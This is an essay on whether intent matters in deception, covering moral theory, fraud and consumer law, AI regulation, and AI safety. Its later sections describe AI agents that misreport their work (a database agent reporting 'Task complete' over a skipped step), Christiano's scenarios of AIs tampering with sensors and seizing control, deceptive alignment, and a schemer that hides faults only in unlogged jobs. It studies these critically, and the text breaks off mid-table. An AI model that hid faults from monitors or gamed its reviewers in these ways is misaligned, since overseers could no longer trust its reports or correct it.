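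Scanlon's own theory, contractualism, is based on principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. Two of his principles appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts*. Principle M prohibits getting someone to do something by leading them to expect a favour in return, if you don't intend to do the favour and can foresee that they will lose significantly. Principle D requires "due care" not to give people reasonable but false expectations about what you will do, if you have good reason to believe that relying on those expectations would cause them significant loss. Both allow for some exceptions or judgement, but only Principle M mentions the misleading person's intentions.

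Scanlon imagines two strangers on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's lost hunting weapon at his feet. If one gestures that he will return the other's weapon in exchange for his own, without intending to, he breaks Principle M. If he only waves his arms carelessly, with good reason to think it looks like an offer, he breaks Principle D, and the other stranger may go hungry in either case.

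Principle D is about what someone will do, whereas a survey reports what someone has done. But a buyer relies on a survey in much the same way, so it seems reasonable to extend the principle to reports. If so, Tom broke a duty of care to the buyer even though he never meant to mislead.

A harder objection is that both principles apply only when someone stands to lose a lot, so a harmless lie breaks neither. Contractualists can answer that people also have reason to reject principles that would let others manipulate them harmlessly. But that answer requires a further principle, which would probably depend on the manipulator's intentions. Due care explains well why unintended deception can be wrong, but it leaves open whether lying is also wrong for another reason.

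How Tom and Ruth compare depends on the account. The financial harm was the same, so the table leaves out whether the outcomes were equally bad.

| Account | Was Tom's report as wrong as Ruth's? | Is Tom as blameworthy as Ruth? |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian | No, if using the buyer's reason is a further wrong | No |
| Shiffrin | Only if he noticed that he didn't believe the line | Less clear, even if he noticed |
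| Double effect | Not necessarily, but he has no adequate excuse | Usually not |
| Thomson and Scanlon | Yes, in the sense that both were impermissible | No, because her reasons were worse |
| Consequentialism | Yes, if the expected harm was the same | Depends on what blaming each would achieve |
| Due care | Both were wrong, but Ruth may have broken a further duty | Usually not |

Some of this disagreement is about the word "wrong". If it means only "impermissible", one act can't be more wrong than another, and Tom's report was as wrong as Ruth's. If wrongness comes in degrees, Ruth's aim can make her report more wrong than Tom's.

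### Where does indifference belong?

Suppose a fourth surveyor, Max, also skips the loft. He writes "Roof inspected and sound" to look thorough, and would have written it whatever was in the loft. He fits Harry Frankfurt's description of a bullshitter better than Tom does, because Max is trying to create an impression of himself.

Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July speaker who praises the country's founders at length. The speaker isn't trying to deceive anyone about American history, but wants the audience to think of him as a patriot. A bullshitter can therefore aim to deceive without caring whether his statements are false. He hides the fact that their truth doesn't matter to him.

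Frankfurt concludes that "bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are", since a liar at least pays attention to the facts. He may be right about the long-term effect on people's respect for truth, but that doesn't show that Max wronged the buyer more than Ruth did. What Max did was less wrong than what Ruth did, because he wasn't trying to give the buyer a false belief about the roof, but worse than what Leila did, because he could easily have checked and didn't care enough to do so.

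Indifference may be enough for manipulation. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulators influence people without caring whether their methods reveal good reasons to those people. On that view, Max's neglect of the buyer's reasons is itself part of the wrong.

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply Frankfurt's idea to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because its purpose is to write convincing text. Whether it also produces the hard kind depends on whether it can have intentions.

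Critics can object that indifference is itself an attitude. If a model has no attitudes, calling it indifferent describes its output without giving us a reason to blame it.

Models are also sometimes sensitive to the truth. The shopping assistant's claims in *Machine Bullshit* mostly followed the facts until training weakened the link. "Bullshit" therefore describes some trained behaviour better than it describes language models in general. Even a model that fits the description isn't necessarily as blameworthy as Max.

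### Does the method matter when the effect is the same?

Many people think it is better to mislead someone with a true statement than to lie. Alexander and Sherwin (2003) note that the prevailing moral theories strongly condemn lying in particular. If lying deserves this special condemnation, how someone causes a false belief matters as well as the belief itself.

Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that lying isn't generally worse than misleading. In her example, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a deadly peanut allergy, so he cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks about peanuts, he answers truthfully that he didn't put any in. It is hard to believe that telling her the meal was safe would have been worse. Saul does accept that someone's choice between lying and misleading can sometimes tell us about their character.

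The example is convincing about method, but it can't show that intention is irrelevant, because George means to kill Frieda whichever answer he gives. The case of Ruth and Tom varies the intention instead. They use the same words, but only Ruth aims to mislead.

Jonathan Adler and others defend a moral difference between lying and misleading. One argument is that listeners share responsibility for the conclusions they draw from a true statement. That may apply to a buyer who reads too much into a vague hint, but it hardly applies to Frieda, who asked a sensible question and drew the obvious conclusion. Clea Rees argues that misleading can be worse than lying, because it exploits more of the listener's trust.

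Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, instead draws the important moral line between conveying a falsehood and causing a false belief without conveying one. Cohen thinks George's answer is deception because it conveys a falsehood, even though the words are true. But suppose one shop advertises a discount for cash while another, charging the same prices, announces a surcharge for cards. Customers may wrongly think the first shop is cheaper, though neither shop has conveyed a falsehood. Cohen calls this manipulation, and thinks it is usually less serious than deception and often not wrong at all.

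A duty to make sure that other people reason well requires us to help them, and duties to help are usually weaker than duties to refrain from something, such as conveying falsehoods. Cohen applies this even to someone who deliberately confuses a listener with too much accurate detail.

That verdict would be lenient for a surveyor who mentioned the rot only on page 312 of a 400-page report. The buyer pays the surveyor partly to pick out what matters. Cohen accepts that context can make a duty to help as strict as a duty not to deceive, and a survey seems a good example.

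A person's role can also make silence deceptive. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, quotes Thomas Carson's view that withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it. In the customer records case, the reviewer expects the report to mention any major step the agent skipped. Failing to mention that the merging was skipped could therefore be as serious as denying it, at least if the agent meant to mislead.

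So the method matters mainly when it changes what people can fairly rely on. Tom can't complain that the buyer read too much into his report, because he plainly said that he had inspected the roof.

### Can a pattern be worse than one lie?

Suppose Ruth lies once, while Tom uses his line in 200 reports a year for ten years. If one loft in 20 is rotten, about 100 of his clients each face a £20,000 bill, or £2 million in total. A consequentialist would judge Tom's habit far worse than Ruth's lie.

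A contractualist may object to adding up the losses. John Rawls criticized utilitarianism for ignoring the distinction between persons. Tom's clients lose £2 million between them, but each can complain only of losing £20,000, just as Ruth's client can. On this view, Tom has committed many wrongs, but their number doesn't make any one of them worse than Ruth's.

Repetition also changes what Tom has reason to believe. After the first complaint, he might blame the rotten roof on bad luck. By the tenth, he has good reason to think that his reports mislead people, so carrying on is a clearer breach of due care. He can also now foresee their false beliefs as a side effect, and the doctrine of double effect would require a serious reason for allowing them to continue. If he then keeps the line because misled buyers bring him work, he is deceiving them intentionally.

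An AI system can reach this scale much faster because many people use the same model. At the 1.8% rate of severe overselling mentioned earlier, a million similar coding sessions would include 18,000 severe cases, even if the model never planned to mislead anyone. Each reviewer might see only one case and reasonably take it for an accident, but a company that receives thousands of complaints has much less excuse for doing so.

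## Who is responsible when no one meant to deceive?

The developer is usually the best candidate for responsibility, because a company can be at fault for misleading people without meaning to. The seriousness of the fault depends on what the company knew about its training and what it did with that knowledge. Legal standards vary because the rules serve different purposes. A fraud claim requires showing that someone knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, but a consumer regulator can act against a misleading practice without showing either.

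### From intention to innocence

Criminal law has an unusually precise scale of fault. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for US state laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, recognises four grades, and Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks them from most to least culpable. Adapted to false beliefs, they are roughly as follows:

- **Purpose:** Someone wants to cause the false belief.
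- **Knowledge:** They don't want to cause it, but are practically certain that they will.
- **Recklessness:** They know there is a substantial risk of causing it, have no good enough reason to take that risk, and go ahead anyway.
- **Negligence:** They don't notice such a risk, but should have.

Under strict liability, a person is legally responsible for a harm even if they did nothing wrong. The Code permits this only as an exception, mostly for minor offences.

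Among the surveyors, Ruth acted on purpose. Max was reckless about the roof, because he knew he hadn't looked in the loft and vouched for it anyway. Tom was negligent at first, and would become reckless as the complaints came in. Leila wasn't even negligent, although strict liability could still make her pay for the repairs.

Recklessness and negligence both depend on whether the risk was worth taking. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test. People are careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, allowing for how likely that harm is.

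Suppose the 18,000 severe cases of overselling in a million coding sessions all come from one developer's agent in a year. If each case costs a user £100 on average, the harm totals £1.8 million. Suppose also that the developer could halve the rate by paying £500,000 for reviewers to read full logs during training. This would prevent £900,000 of harm, so by Hand's test the developer would be careless not to do it. If each case cost only £50, the same precaution would prevent £450,000 of harm, and the developer could reasonably skip it. Outsiders rarely have the figures to make this calculation.

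### A developer who finds out

The company behind the database agent might reward reports that reviewers approve without anyone there suspecting a problem. Whether the company is negligent depends on what a competent developer should know. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball was a warning in 2017, but a fairly obscure one. Since Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that common training methods can raise approval without raising correctness, developers have had much less excuse for being surprised.

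Then an engineer reads the full logs behind 500 approved reports and finds that 40 of them hide a skipped step. Reviewers had rejected most of the honest reports of similar failures. The company becomes at least reckless when its managers see these results but start another round of training with the same reviewers and the same short logs to avoid delaying the next release.

It is less clear that the company misleads people knowingly. With a million sessions a year, the company can be practically certain that its agent will mislead somebody. But a government that opens a motorway can be just as certain that somebody will die on it, and we don't treat the minister as a killer, because the motorway is worth the risk and its builders put up crash barriers. Recklessness is the more useful charge against the company because, to judge it, we have to ask what the company gained by carrying on and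 what a remedy would have cost.

If the company keeps the old training because misled customers renew their subscriptions, it is deceiving them on purpose, even if the agent is only acting out of habit.

The company could also try to stay ignorant by telling its engineers not to read the logs. But under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it isn't. A harder problem arises when knowledge is scattered within the company, so that the engineer knows about the 40 reports but the executive who approves the training has never heard of them. Neither may be very blameworthy, but the company is still at fault for having no way to get the finding to the person who needed it.

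### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers doubt that anyone is responsible for what a learning machine does. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) relates deceptive chatbots to a problem that Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004.

Matthias assumed that people are responsible only for what they can predict and control. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict and control it well enough. But a learning machine changes with experience in ways its maker can't foresee, so the maker isn't responsible for what it then does. The machine can't be responsible either. So we must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

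The customer records case seems to fit this argument, at least if the agent wrote its report out of habit, because then nobody meant to mislead the reviewer.

One weakness of this argument is that it requires too much foresight before anyone can be held responsible. The company couldn't have predicted that its agent would skip this particular merge, but it could have predicted that an agent trained in this way would hide some of its failures. Similarly, the owner of a dog that bites can be responsible without knowing which visitor it will bite next. On this view, the responsibility gap narrows as evidence builds up, though it may be real for the first few victims of a new kind of failure.

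Another reply is that releasing a machine you can't predict is itself a choice, and unpredictability is normally a reason to take extra care. A chemist who mixes unknown compounds in a crowded room can't escape blame by saying that nobody could have foreseen the explosion. This reply is persuasive when a developer has skipped sensible tests, but less so when the developer tested carefully and harm still occurred. Almost every useful invention has some effects that nobody foresaw, and blaming inventors for all of them would mean blaming them for bad luck.

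We can also separate who is to blame from who should pay. Strict liability exists partly for cases where someone suffers a loss and nobody is at fault. The EU's 2024 directive on defective products takes this approach and counts software as a product. But it wouldn't help the firm with the duplicate customers, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes damage to data used for professional purposes.

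Narwane and colleagues think responsibility is hard to assign for a different reason. They suggest that a chatbot's training and the user's readiness to treat it like a person "co-produce" the deception, and they call for research on "distributed responsibility". They admit that calling users complicit may seem harsh, but hope that users who recognise their part can take back some control.

Users contribute to the harm, but that alone doesn't make it their fault, just as carrying a wallet doesn't make it someone's fault that their pocket was picked. The reviewer of the customer records relied on a report that was meant for reviewers to rely on. Spreading responsibility across a thousand raters, a dozen engineers and every user would also leave none of them with much reason to fix anything, because each would bear only a small share. Courts mostly avoid this problem by treating the company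 as a single legal person that can owe money and obey orders.

The replies still leave a gap in blame. When a careful developer's agent misleads someone in an entirely new way, the victim may have nobody to resent. But Leila's client is in the same position, even though no machine was involved.

### What a court needs to find fraud

English courts dealt with sincere but false statements long before they had to deal with computers. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), a tramway company had told investors in its prospectus that it had the right to use steam power. It still needed consent from the Board of Trade, which the directors had assumed was a formality. The Board largely refused, the company failed, and Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares, sued the directors for deceit.

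He lost in the House of Lords because the directors had honestly believed what they wrote. The judges held that a false statement is fraud only if the speaker knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or is reckless about whether it is true. An honest belief isn't fraudulent just because the grounds for it are poor. The speaker must also intend the other person to rely on the statement, and that person must rely on it and suffer a loss as a result.

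In this area of law, "reckless" means roughly not caring about the truth. Max fits that description, so a court could find him liable for deceit even though he never tried to hide the rot. English law therefore groups Frankfurt's bullshitter with the liar. Tom is harder to classify because he has never considered whether his line is true. England's Fraud Act 2006 makes fraud by false representation a crime. It likewise covers people who know only that their statement *might* be untrue or misleading, but they must also act dishonestly and aim to gain something or cause a loss.

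Victims of a merely careless statement had little protection until *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency had asked a bank whether one of its customers was creditworthy, received a favourable answer and lost heavily when the customer failed. The House of Lords held that people who accept responsibility for a statement can owe a duty to be careful. The agency still lost the case, because the bank had given its answer "without responsibility".

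Intent also affects how much the victim can recover. Suppose the buyer paid £300,000 for the house, which was worth only £280,000 because of the rot, and then a crash in the housing market cut its value to £230,000. If Ruth's lie led to the purchase, the buyer can generally recover the whole £70,000. If the surveyor was only careless, the buyer could normally recover only £20,000, because the crash had nothing to do with the roof. A careless surveyor, unlike a fraudulent one, can also ask the court to reduce the damages if the buyer was careless too.

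The firm with the duplicate customers would have trouble suing anyone for deceit over the words "Task complete". It can't sue the agent, which isn't a legal person. It could argue that the agent's statements are the company's. But it would have to show that someone at the company knew this statement was false or didn't care whether it was, and nobody there had read it.

It would be easier to hold the company liable for its own statements. If it advertised the agent's reports as reliable after its managers had seen the 40 misleading ones, people made a claim they had reason to disbelieve, and *Derry v Peek* applies regardless of what goes on inside the agent. A claim for carelessness would need less proof about anyone's state of mind, but a disclaimer in the terms of service might defeat it, as one defeated the advertising agency's claim.

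### A practice that is likely to mislead

US consumer law doesn't start from anyone's state of mind. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, summarised its approach in a letter to Congress. According to the FTC (1983), a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- It involves a statement, omission or other conduct that is likely to mislead consumers.
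- Those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The matter is "material", meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

Nobody has to show that the seller meant to mislead, or even that anyone was misled. But a seller isn't liable for every foolish misreading. The letter quotes an earlier decision that a bakery may sell "Danish pastry" in America even if a few customers think it comes from Denmark.

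Intent still matters as evidence. If a seller intended customers to read an advertisement a certain way, the FTC presumes that reading is reasonable. If the seller knew, or should have known, that a claim was false, the FTC presumes the claim mattered to customers.

This test fits the database report much better than the law of deceit does. The FTC looks at the overall impression, and it warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline. The heading "Task complete" above a list that omits the merging is close to a textbook example of a misleading headline. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" might not protect the company either, since the FTC also says in the letter that routine disclaimers may not correct a misleading message.

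In 2026 the agency proposed applying this test to AI in a way that makes intention partly relevant again. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that a company may deceive consumers if it deliberately steers a model's outputs away from what they reasonably expect, which is normally accuracy. The company's motive makes no difference, and even obeying a state law might not excuse it, though a clear and prominent disclosure could. Inaccurate outputs or hallucinations alone would not break the law.

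So a company would have to have made a deliberate design choice, but it need not have aimed to deceive anyone. Trained concealment is hard to classify by this standard. The developer of the database agent did choose to reward approval, but it hoped that doing so would also make the agent accurate. Before the engineer's discovery, the hidden omissions look more like hallucinations. The case for calling this steering is much stronger afterwards, because the company is then knowingly training for something other than what its customers expect.

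The law firm ZwillGen criticises the FTC's proposal for not settling whether a developer who trains a model to resist sycophancy is overriding what users want or preventing inaccuracy. ZwillGen adds that hallucinations "do not happen in a vacuum", a fair objection to treating them as merely a limit of the technology. The proposal isn't a binding rule, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* describes it as applying the agency's long-standing deception test to a new kind of product.

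### What the FTC is investigating

The FTC has also opened an investigation into AI companies. In October 2026 it demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about security incidents, safeguards, privacy and marketing (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The demands followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

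The FTC hasn't said whether its investigation will judge effects or intent. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the demands and declined to comment further. Effects would be a reasonable guess, because the FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices.

An unreleased model has no customers to mislead, so the agency may care less about whether a model deceived anyone than whether the companies misled the public about their products' safety. Its request for marketing material fits that reading. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI that month, similarly alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

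The FTC could also call a practice unfair without calling it deceptive. Under its policy on unfairness, unjustified injury to consumers is the main test and can be enough by itself.

### The European ban and the Californian report

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use certain manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must seriously impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

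The Act refers to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", which is ambiguous because "purposefully" could apply to both adjectives. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) apply it only to "manipulative". They state that "intent is not a necessary requirement", since an effect is enough.

The guidelines also describe almost exactly the process that Lang and colleagues modelled. A system may learn deceptive techniques because they improve its performance, and the ban can apply whether or not its provider wanted this. The guidelines list RLHF as one way a system might learn to manipulate people. Even a "purposefully manipulative" technique only has to be designed to manipulate people or "objectively" aim to do so, which is close to the functional definition of deception.

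But this is not strict liability, because the Commission expects providers to take feasible and proportionate steps against harms they can reasonably foresee. A system that hallucinates may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if it is neither intended nor used for sensitive work such as health care. These exceptions resemble a test for negligence. The Commission also says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because breaking them carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Billing the same customer twice is very unlikely to count as significant harm.

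The guidelines don't bind the courts. As LexisNexis' *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act* notes, the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on interpretation, and it could read "purposefully" differently.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, addresses models that deceive their own developers. It sets up a system for reporting "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that these incidents include a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California State Assembly adds that deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring it out.

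The phrase "to subvert" could describe the model's aim or only the effect of its behaviour. If it requires an aim, a developer could decline to report an incident for lack of proof that the model had one. If the effect is enough, a trained habit of hiding errors from monitors could qualify. On either reading, the clause covers only deception of the model's developer. The agent in the AISI exercise invented identities to fool the maintainer of a software project, who wasn't its developer, so that deception alone wouldn't meet the description.

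### Does a rule's purpose explain when intent matters?

These rules differ partly because some exist to punish, some to compensate and some to prevent harm.

| Rule | Main purpose | State of mind required | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal fraud in England | Punishment | Dishonesty, and knowing the statement is or might be untrue or misleading | Prison or a fine |
| Deceit | Compensation | Knowledge or not caring about the truth | Damages for all direct losses |
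| Negligent misstatement | Compensation | Lack of care is enough | Damages for foreseeable losses |
| FTC rule on deception | Prevention | None | Often an order to stop |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Prevention | None, but precautions can help the provider | A ban and large fines |
| SB 53 reporting | Prevention | Unclear | A report to the state |

Purpose explains the first and fourth rows well. Criminal punishment publicly marks someone as deserving blame, so it would be unjust without a guilty mind. An order to stop using a misleading advertisement implies much less about the advertiser, and customers need it just as much if the advertiser was sincere.

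Compensation alone doesn't explain the law of deceit. If the only aim were to make up for the victim's loss, Peek had as good a claim as any victim of a swindler, because he lost his money in the same way. One explanation is that a false statement can spread to any number of people, and making honest speakers pay all of them could ruin people for ordinary mistakes. Courts therefore require a worse state of mind before they award the more generous damages.

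The AI Act presents the opposite puzzle because it allows very large fines without requiring intent. But it limits who pays in other ways, including a threshold of significant harm and an allowance for providers who took proper precautions. The severity of the penalty seems to matter at least as much as the purpose of the rule. The heavier the penalty, the more a rule requires before imposing it, though the requirement may be serious harm or a lack of care instead of bad intent.

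Klenk (2024) points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that different definitions of manipulation lead to different requirements for designers and regulators. A very broad legal definition catches more cases, but it can burden designers with too many demands. The same applies to deception. A standard like Evans and colleagues' "negligent falsehood" could work for deciding when a developer must correct a product, but it would be far too broad for deciding whom to send to prison.

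None of these rules requires proof that an AI system itself intended anything, except SB 53 on one reading of "to subvert". Where intent or knowledge matters, it is that of the people and companies behind the system. Their emails, test results and training decisions are much easier to examine than a model's aims.

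## Does it matter for safety whether the deception was intended?

A system can be dangerous without intending to deceive anyone, because people act on false beliefs whether or not anyone meant to cause them. Some researchers think that systems which have only learned to look successful could eventually cause a catastrophe. Intention matters more for choosing safeguards, because a system that plans to mislead can look for the checks and avoid them, whereas honest errors turn up wherever auditors look. But a habit learned in training can also escape the checks if training has already removed the faults they would catch.

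### Danger without a plan

Tarsney thinks a persuasive system is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Tarsney also sets intention aside because whether AI systems have mental states depends largely on which theory of mental states is correct, and people can disagree about that while expecting the same behaviour. If two philosophers watch a chatbot talk pensioners into a worthless investment, one might think it intends to mislead them and the other that it has no intentions at all. Both can still expect it to fool the next pensioner, so a regulator doesn't need to know which of them is right before stepping in.

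This is a good argument against delaying safety rules until we have a theory of the mind. It doesn't show that a system's inner workings are irrelevant, and Tarsney accepts that knowing a system's intentions might help people manage the risk.

The pensioners would find out once their money was gone, but *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a disaster in which the results keep looking good. Its author, Paul Christiano, was also the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences.

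Trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure, and machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful. For example, the number of reported crimes is easier to measure than the number of actual crimes. A police force can lower the reported figure by catching burglars or by making burglaries harder to report. If AI systems try thousands of policies and keep whatever lowers that figure, they will probably find methods of both kinds. The public would then feel safer than it is, even if nobody set out to mislead it. Christiano expects something similar with company profits and with laws that only seem to help people.

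For a while, people can notice the problem and choose a better measure, such as a survey of households. As society becomes more complicated, this work gets too hard for them, so they hand it to AI systems that again pursue something easy to measure. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because many of them really will be getting richer. Humans gradually lose the power to steer society, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper".

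Institutions have always pursued bad measures, and most have survived. But they have often relied on outsiders, such as journalists and whistleblowers, to point out that the figures were wrong. The gradual disaster is plausible only if the outsiders come to depend on the same AI systems for their information, or if the systems become very good at persuading everyone else to ignore those outsiders.

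Christiano takes the idea further in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In the story, AI systems run factories, investments and armies that people no longer understand, so people judge them by results. The early failures are easy to spot. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt the messages coming out of it.

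People respond by punishing results that later prove false and by adding more cameras and auditors. The systems learn to make sure nothing looks wrong, even a year later, and for a long time they do this mostly by avoiding real trouble. But machines come to build the cameras and audit the auditors. Eventually they disable the sensors, stop or kill anyone who might intervene, and fill the records with reports that everything is going perfectly.

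The machines in this story have no hidden agenda. They pursue what training rewarded, which is an absence of reported problems. By the end, though, their deception is intended, because they plan to falsify the reports by tampering with sensors. The story therefore supports the claim that a catastrophe doesn't require a hidden agenda. It gives less support to the claim that intention makes no difference, since the worst harm comes after they start planning this. Christiano doesn't offer the story as a forecast, and expects a better outcome.

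In the comments on the 2019 essay, Christiano argued that developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for instance by training them to act in ways that would look acceptable on video. On this view, the fear that an AI will kill everyone is warranted only if the AI has acquired goals that its training didn't specify. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, objected that a system trained to produce acceptable video might tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that most ways of tampering would leave early hints that a weaker AI could recognise, so the protection would fail only at a late stage. If that is right, people have longer to save themselves from systems trained only to look good than from systems with goals of their own.

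### From poor work to catastrophe

In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt calls the behaviour of today's coding agents "apparent-success-seeking", because it makes their work look successful even at the expense of other aims. He doesn't think the agents have coherent hidden goals or are sabotaging anything on purpose. But he thinks the problem would eventually threaten humanity's existence if nobody solved it.

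Unintended deception affects safety most directly through safety research. Greenblatt says the best current plan for managing AI risk is to hand much of this research to AI systems, probably in a hurry, and later to rely on their judgement about whether new models are safe. Such judgements are hard to check, and experts often disagree about them. Suppose a company asks its agents whether a new model is safe, and they skip the analyses most likely to go badly, just as the database agent skipped the merging. The company gets a report that looks thorough and releases a dangerous model, although no agent wanted that.

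Greenblatt calls a world with this problem "Slopolis", where even very capable AI systems produce poor work that looks good, possibly without being aware that it is poor. He expects something like this around the time AI fully takes over AI research. He would worry much more about scheming if models began to reason in a form people can't read, or once they became far more capable.

Companies have a commercial reason to fix faults their customers notice. Greenblatt doubts that this will do enough for safety research, because a company can make its agents excellent at tasks that are easy to check without improving them much at other tasks.

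Alex Mallen, who wrote most of an appendix on the subject, describes a second route, in which the agents themselves take over. Companies may start training agents on real jobs and scoring them on results over long periods. An agent that hid a fault would then lose points if someone found it a month later. Training would favour agents that do the work properly, but also agents that hide faults for longer, for example by tampering with records. A powerful enough agent might find that the most reliable way to keep its results looking good is to take control away from the people who judge them.

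Greenblatt also thinks efforts to remove the problem could produce schemers. A company will tend to drop training methods whose models visibly cheat its customers. It may then keep a model that has stopped cheating, or one that still cheats in training but behaves well elsewhere. A schemer would fit the second description, but so would some other models.

The best reason to worry about unintended deception is that it could cause harm through safety research. This would require only the kind of behaviour Greenblatt has already seen and people who rely on work they can't check. In the other two cases, the systems end up planning to deceive, so a safety team would want to know when habitual deception was becoming planned.

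### What a plan adds

Thormann agrees with Tarsney that a persuasive system is dangerous whatever goes on inside it, but argues that a capacity for strategic deception is a better sign of which systems pose that danger. A strategic deceiver keeps track of what its listener believes and what evidence the listener can see. If a reviewer stops trusting checkmarks and asks for test results, the deceiver can invent them. Definitions based only on effects don't separate such a system from one with a fixed habit, so they produce more false alarms.

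Adapting to an audience doesn't prove that a system has a plan, though, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot therapist showed. Thormann thinks it would be a huge coincidence if a system adapted flexibly without internal states that training had shaped for doing so. Researchers could test the chatbot's flexibility by trying it on gullible users who had nothing else in common with the ones in its training.

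Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) argues that AI systems that sometimes lied or exaggerated would be bad but not necessarily catastrophic. It considers strategic deception more dangerous because the system directs its deceptions towards a goal. A politician who lies to gain power can use what each lie achieves to make the next one easier, whereas a pathological liar tells many people unrelated lies that don't advance a common goal.

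Apollo is especially concerned about "deceptive alignment", in which a system uses strategic deception to pursue goals its developers don't want it to have. It behaves well when it thinks they are watching closely and follows its own goals when it thinks they aren't. Apollo compares it to students who act as if they care about a course until they pass the exam, then forget it all and go back to partying. Their professor would learn very little about their real interest from how they behave in class, and developers would learn just as little about a deceptively aligned system's goals from testing it.

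Intended deception doesn't always undermine tests like this. In *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI*, Byrnes imagines an AI whose training rewards it whenever the balance of a bank account rises. A capable enough system might start sending emails that trick strangers into transferring money. The emails contain deliberate lies, but the AI isn't hiding its goals from its developers and may not know that it is an AI in training. Developers could discover the fraud by reading the emails. A deceptively aligned AI would mislead its developers by performing well, so they might find nothing wrong in its output.

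Byrnes thinks deception in the broad sense is much easier to predict than deceptive alignment. A capable AI will sometimes get more of what it wants from people by misleading them. Models also learn from text in which people deceive one another, and raters may reward them for flattery. People disagree far more about deceptive alignment. Byrnes cites one writer who puts its chance below 1%, a report by Joe Carlsmith that puts it at roughly 25%, and Evan Hubinger, who considers it likely. All three estimates are for the case where nobody takes specific steps to prevent it.

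It matters for safety whom an AI means to deceive. An AI that defrauds strangers may do enormous harm, but one that deceives its developers also makes the evidence they would use to stop it unreliable.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that a system could spoil this evidence by accident. If raters give higher marks to polite reports, the system might learn to write reports so smooth that the raters can hardly see any sign of trouble and trust it by mistake. At release, such a system could be as dangerous as a deceptively aligned one, but it would do nothing to stop the developers from ignoring its reports and inspecting its work.

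A lack of bad news is also harder to interpret when the deception is deliberate. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* compares the risk to a coup, which is hard to see coming because the plotters try to behave in ways that hide it. Loyal officers and careful plotters both salute the president, so the president learns very little from the salutes. There would probably be some warning signs, but they could easily be ambiguous.

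### Three systems and 1,000 reports

A made-up example shows how much the cause can change what an audit finds. A firm uses three AI systems. Each writes 1,000 reports and hides 50 faults, each in a different report. The firm picks 10% of the jobs at random, turns on detailed logging before those jobs start, and runs a standard set of tests on the finished work.

- **Blind error:** The first system's faults can fall anywhere, and the standard tests catch them. The audits find 5 of the 50 on average. If the firm doubles its audits to 20%, they find 10.
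- **Plan:** The second system notices the logging and hides faults only in jobs without it. The audits find nothing. Doubling them makes no difference, because the system still has 800 jobs in which to hide its 50 faults.
- **Habit:** The third system pays no attention to the logging. During training, it lost points for any fault that the standard tests caught, so its remaining faults are all in work that the tests don't cover, such as deciding whether two customers are the same person. Doubling the audits brings in about 10 of its faulty reports instead of 5, but every one of them passes.

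The firm could change its audits in two other ways. It could switch on the logging for every job, so that the second system can't tell which ones it will audit. Or it could leave the logging alone and have experts check the parts that the tests don't cover. These are the average numbers of faults that each approach would find:

| System | 10% audited | 20% audited | 20% audited, with logging on every job | 20% audited, with expert checks |
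|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind error | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Plan | 0 | 0 | 10, if it keeps hiding faults | 0 |
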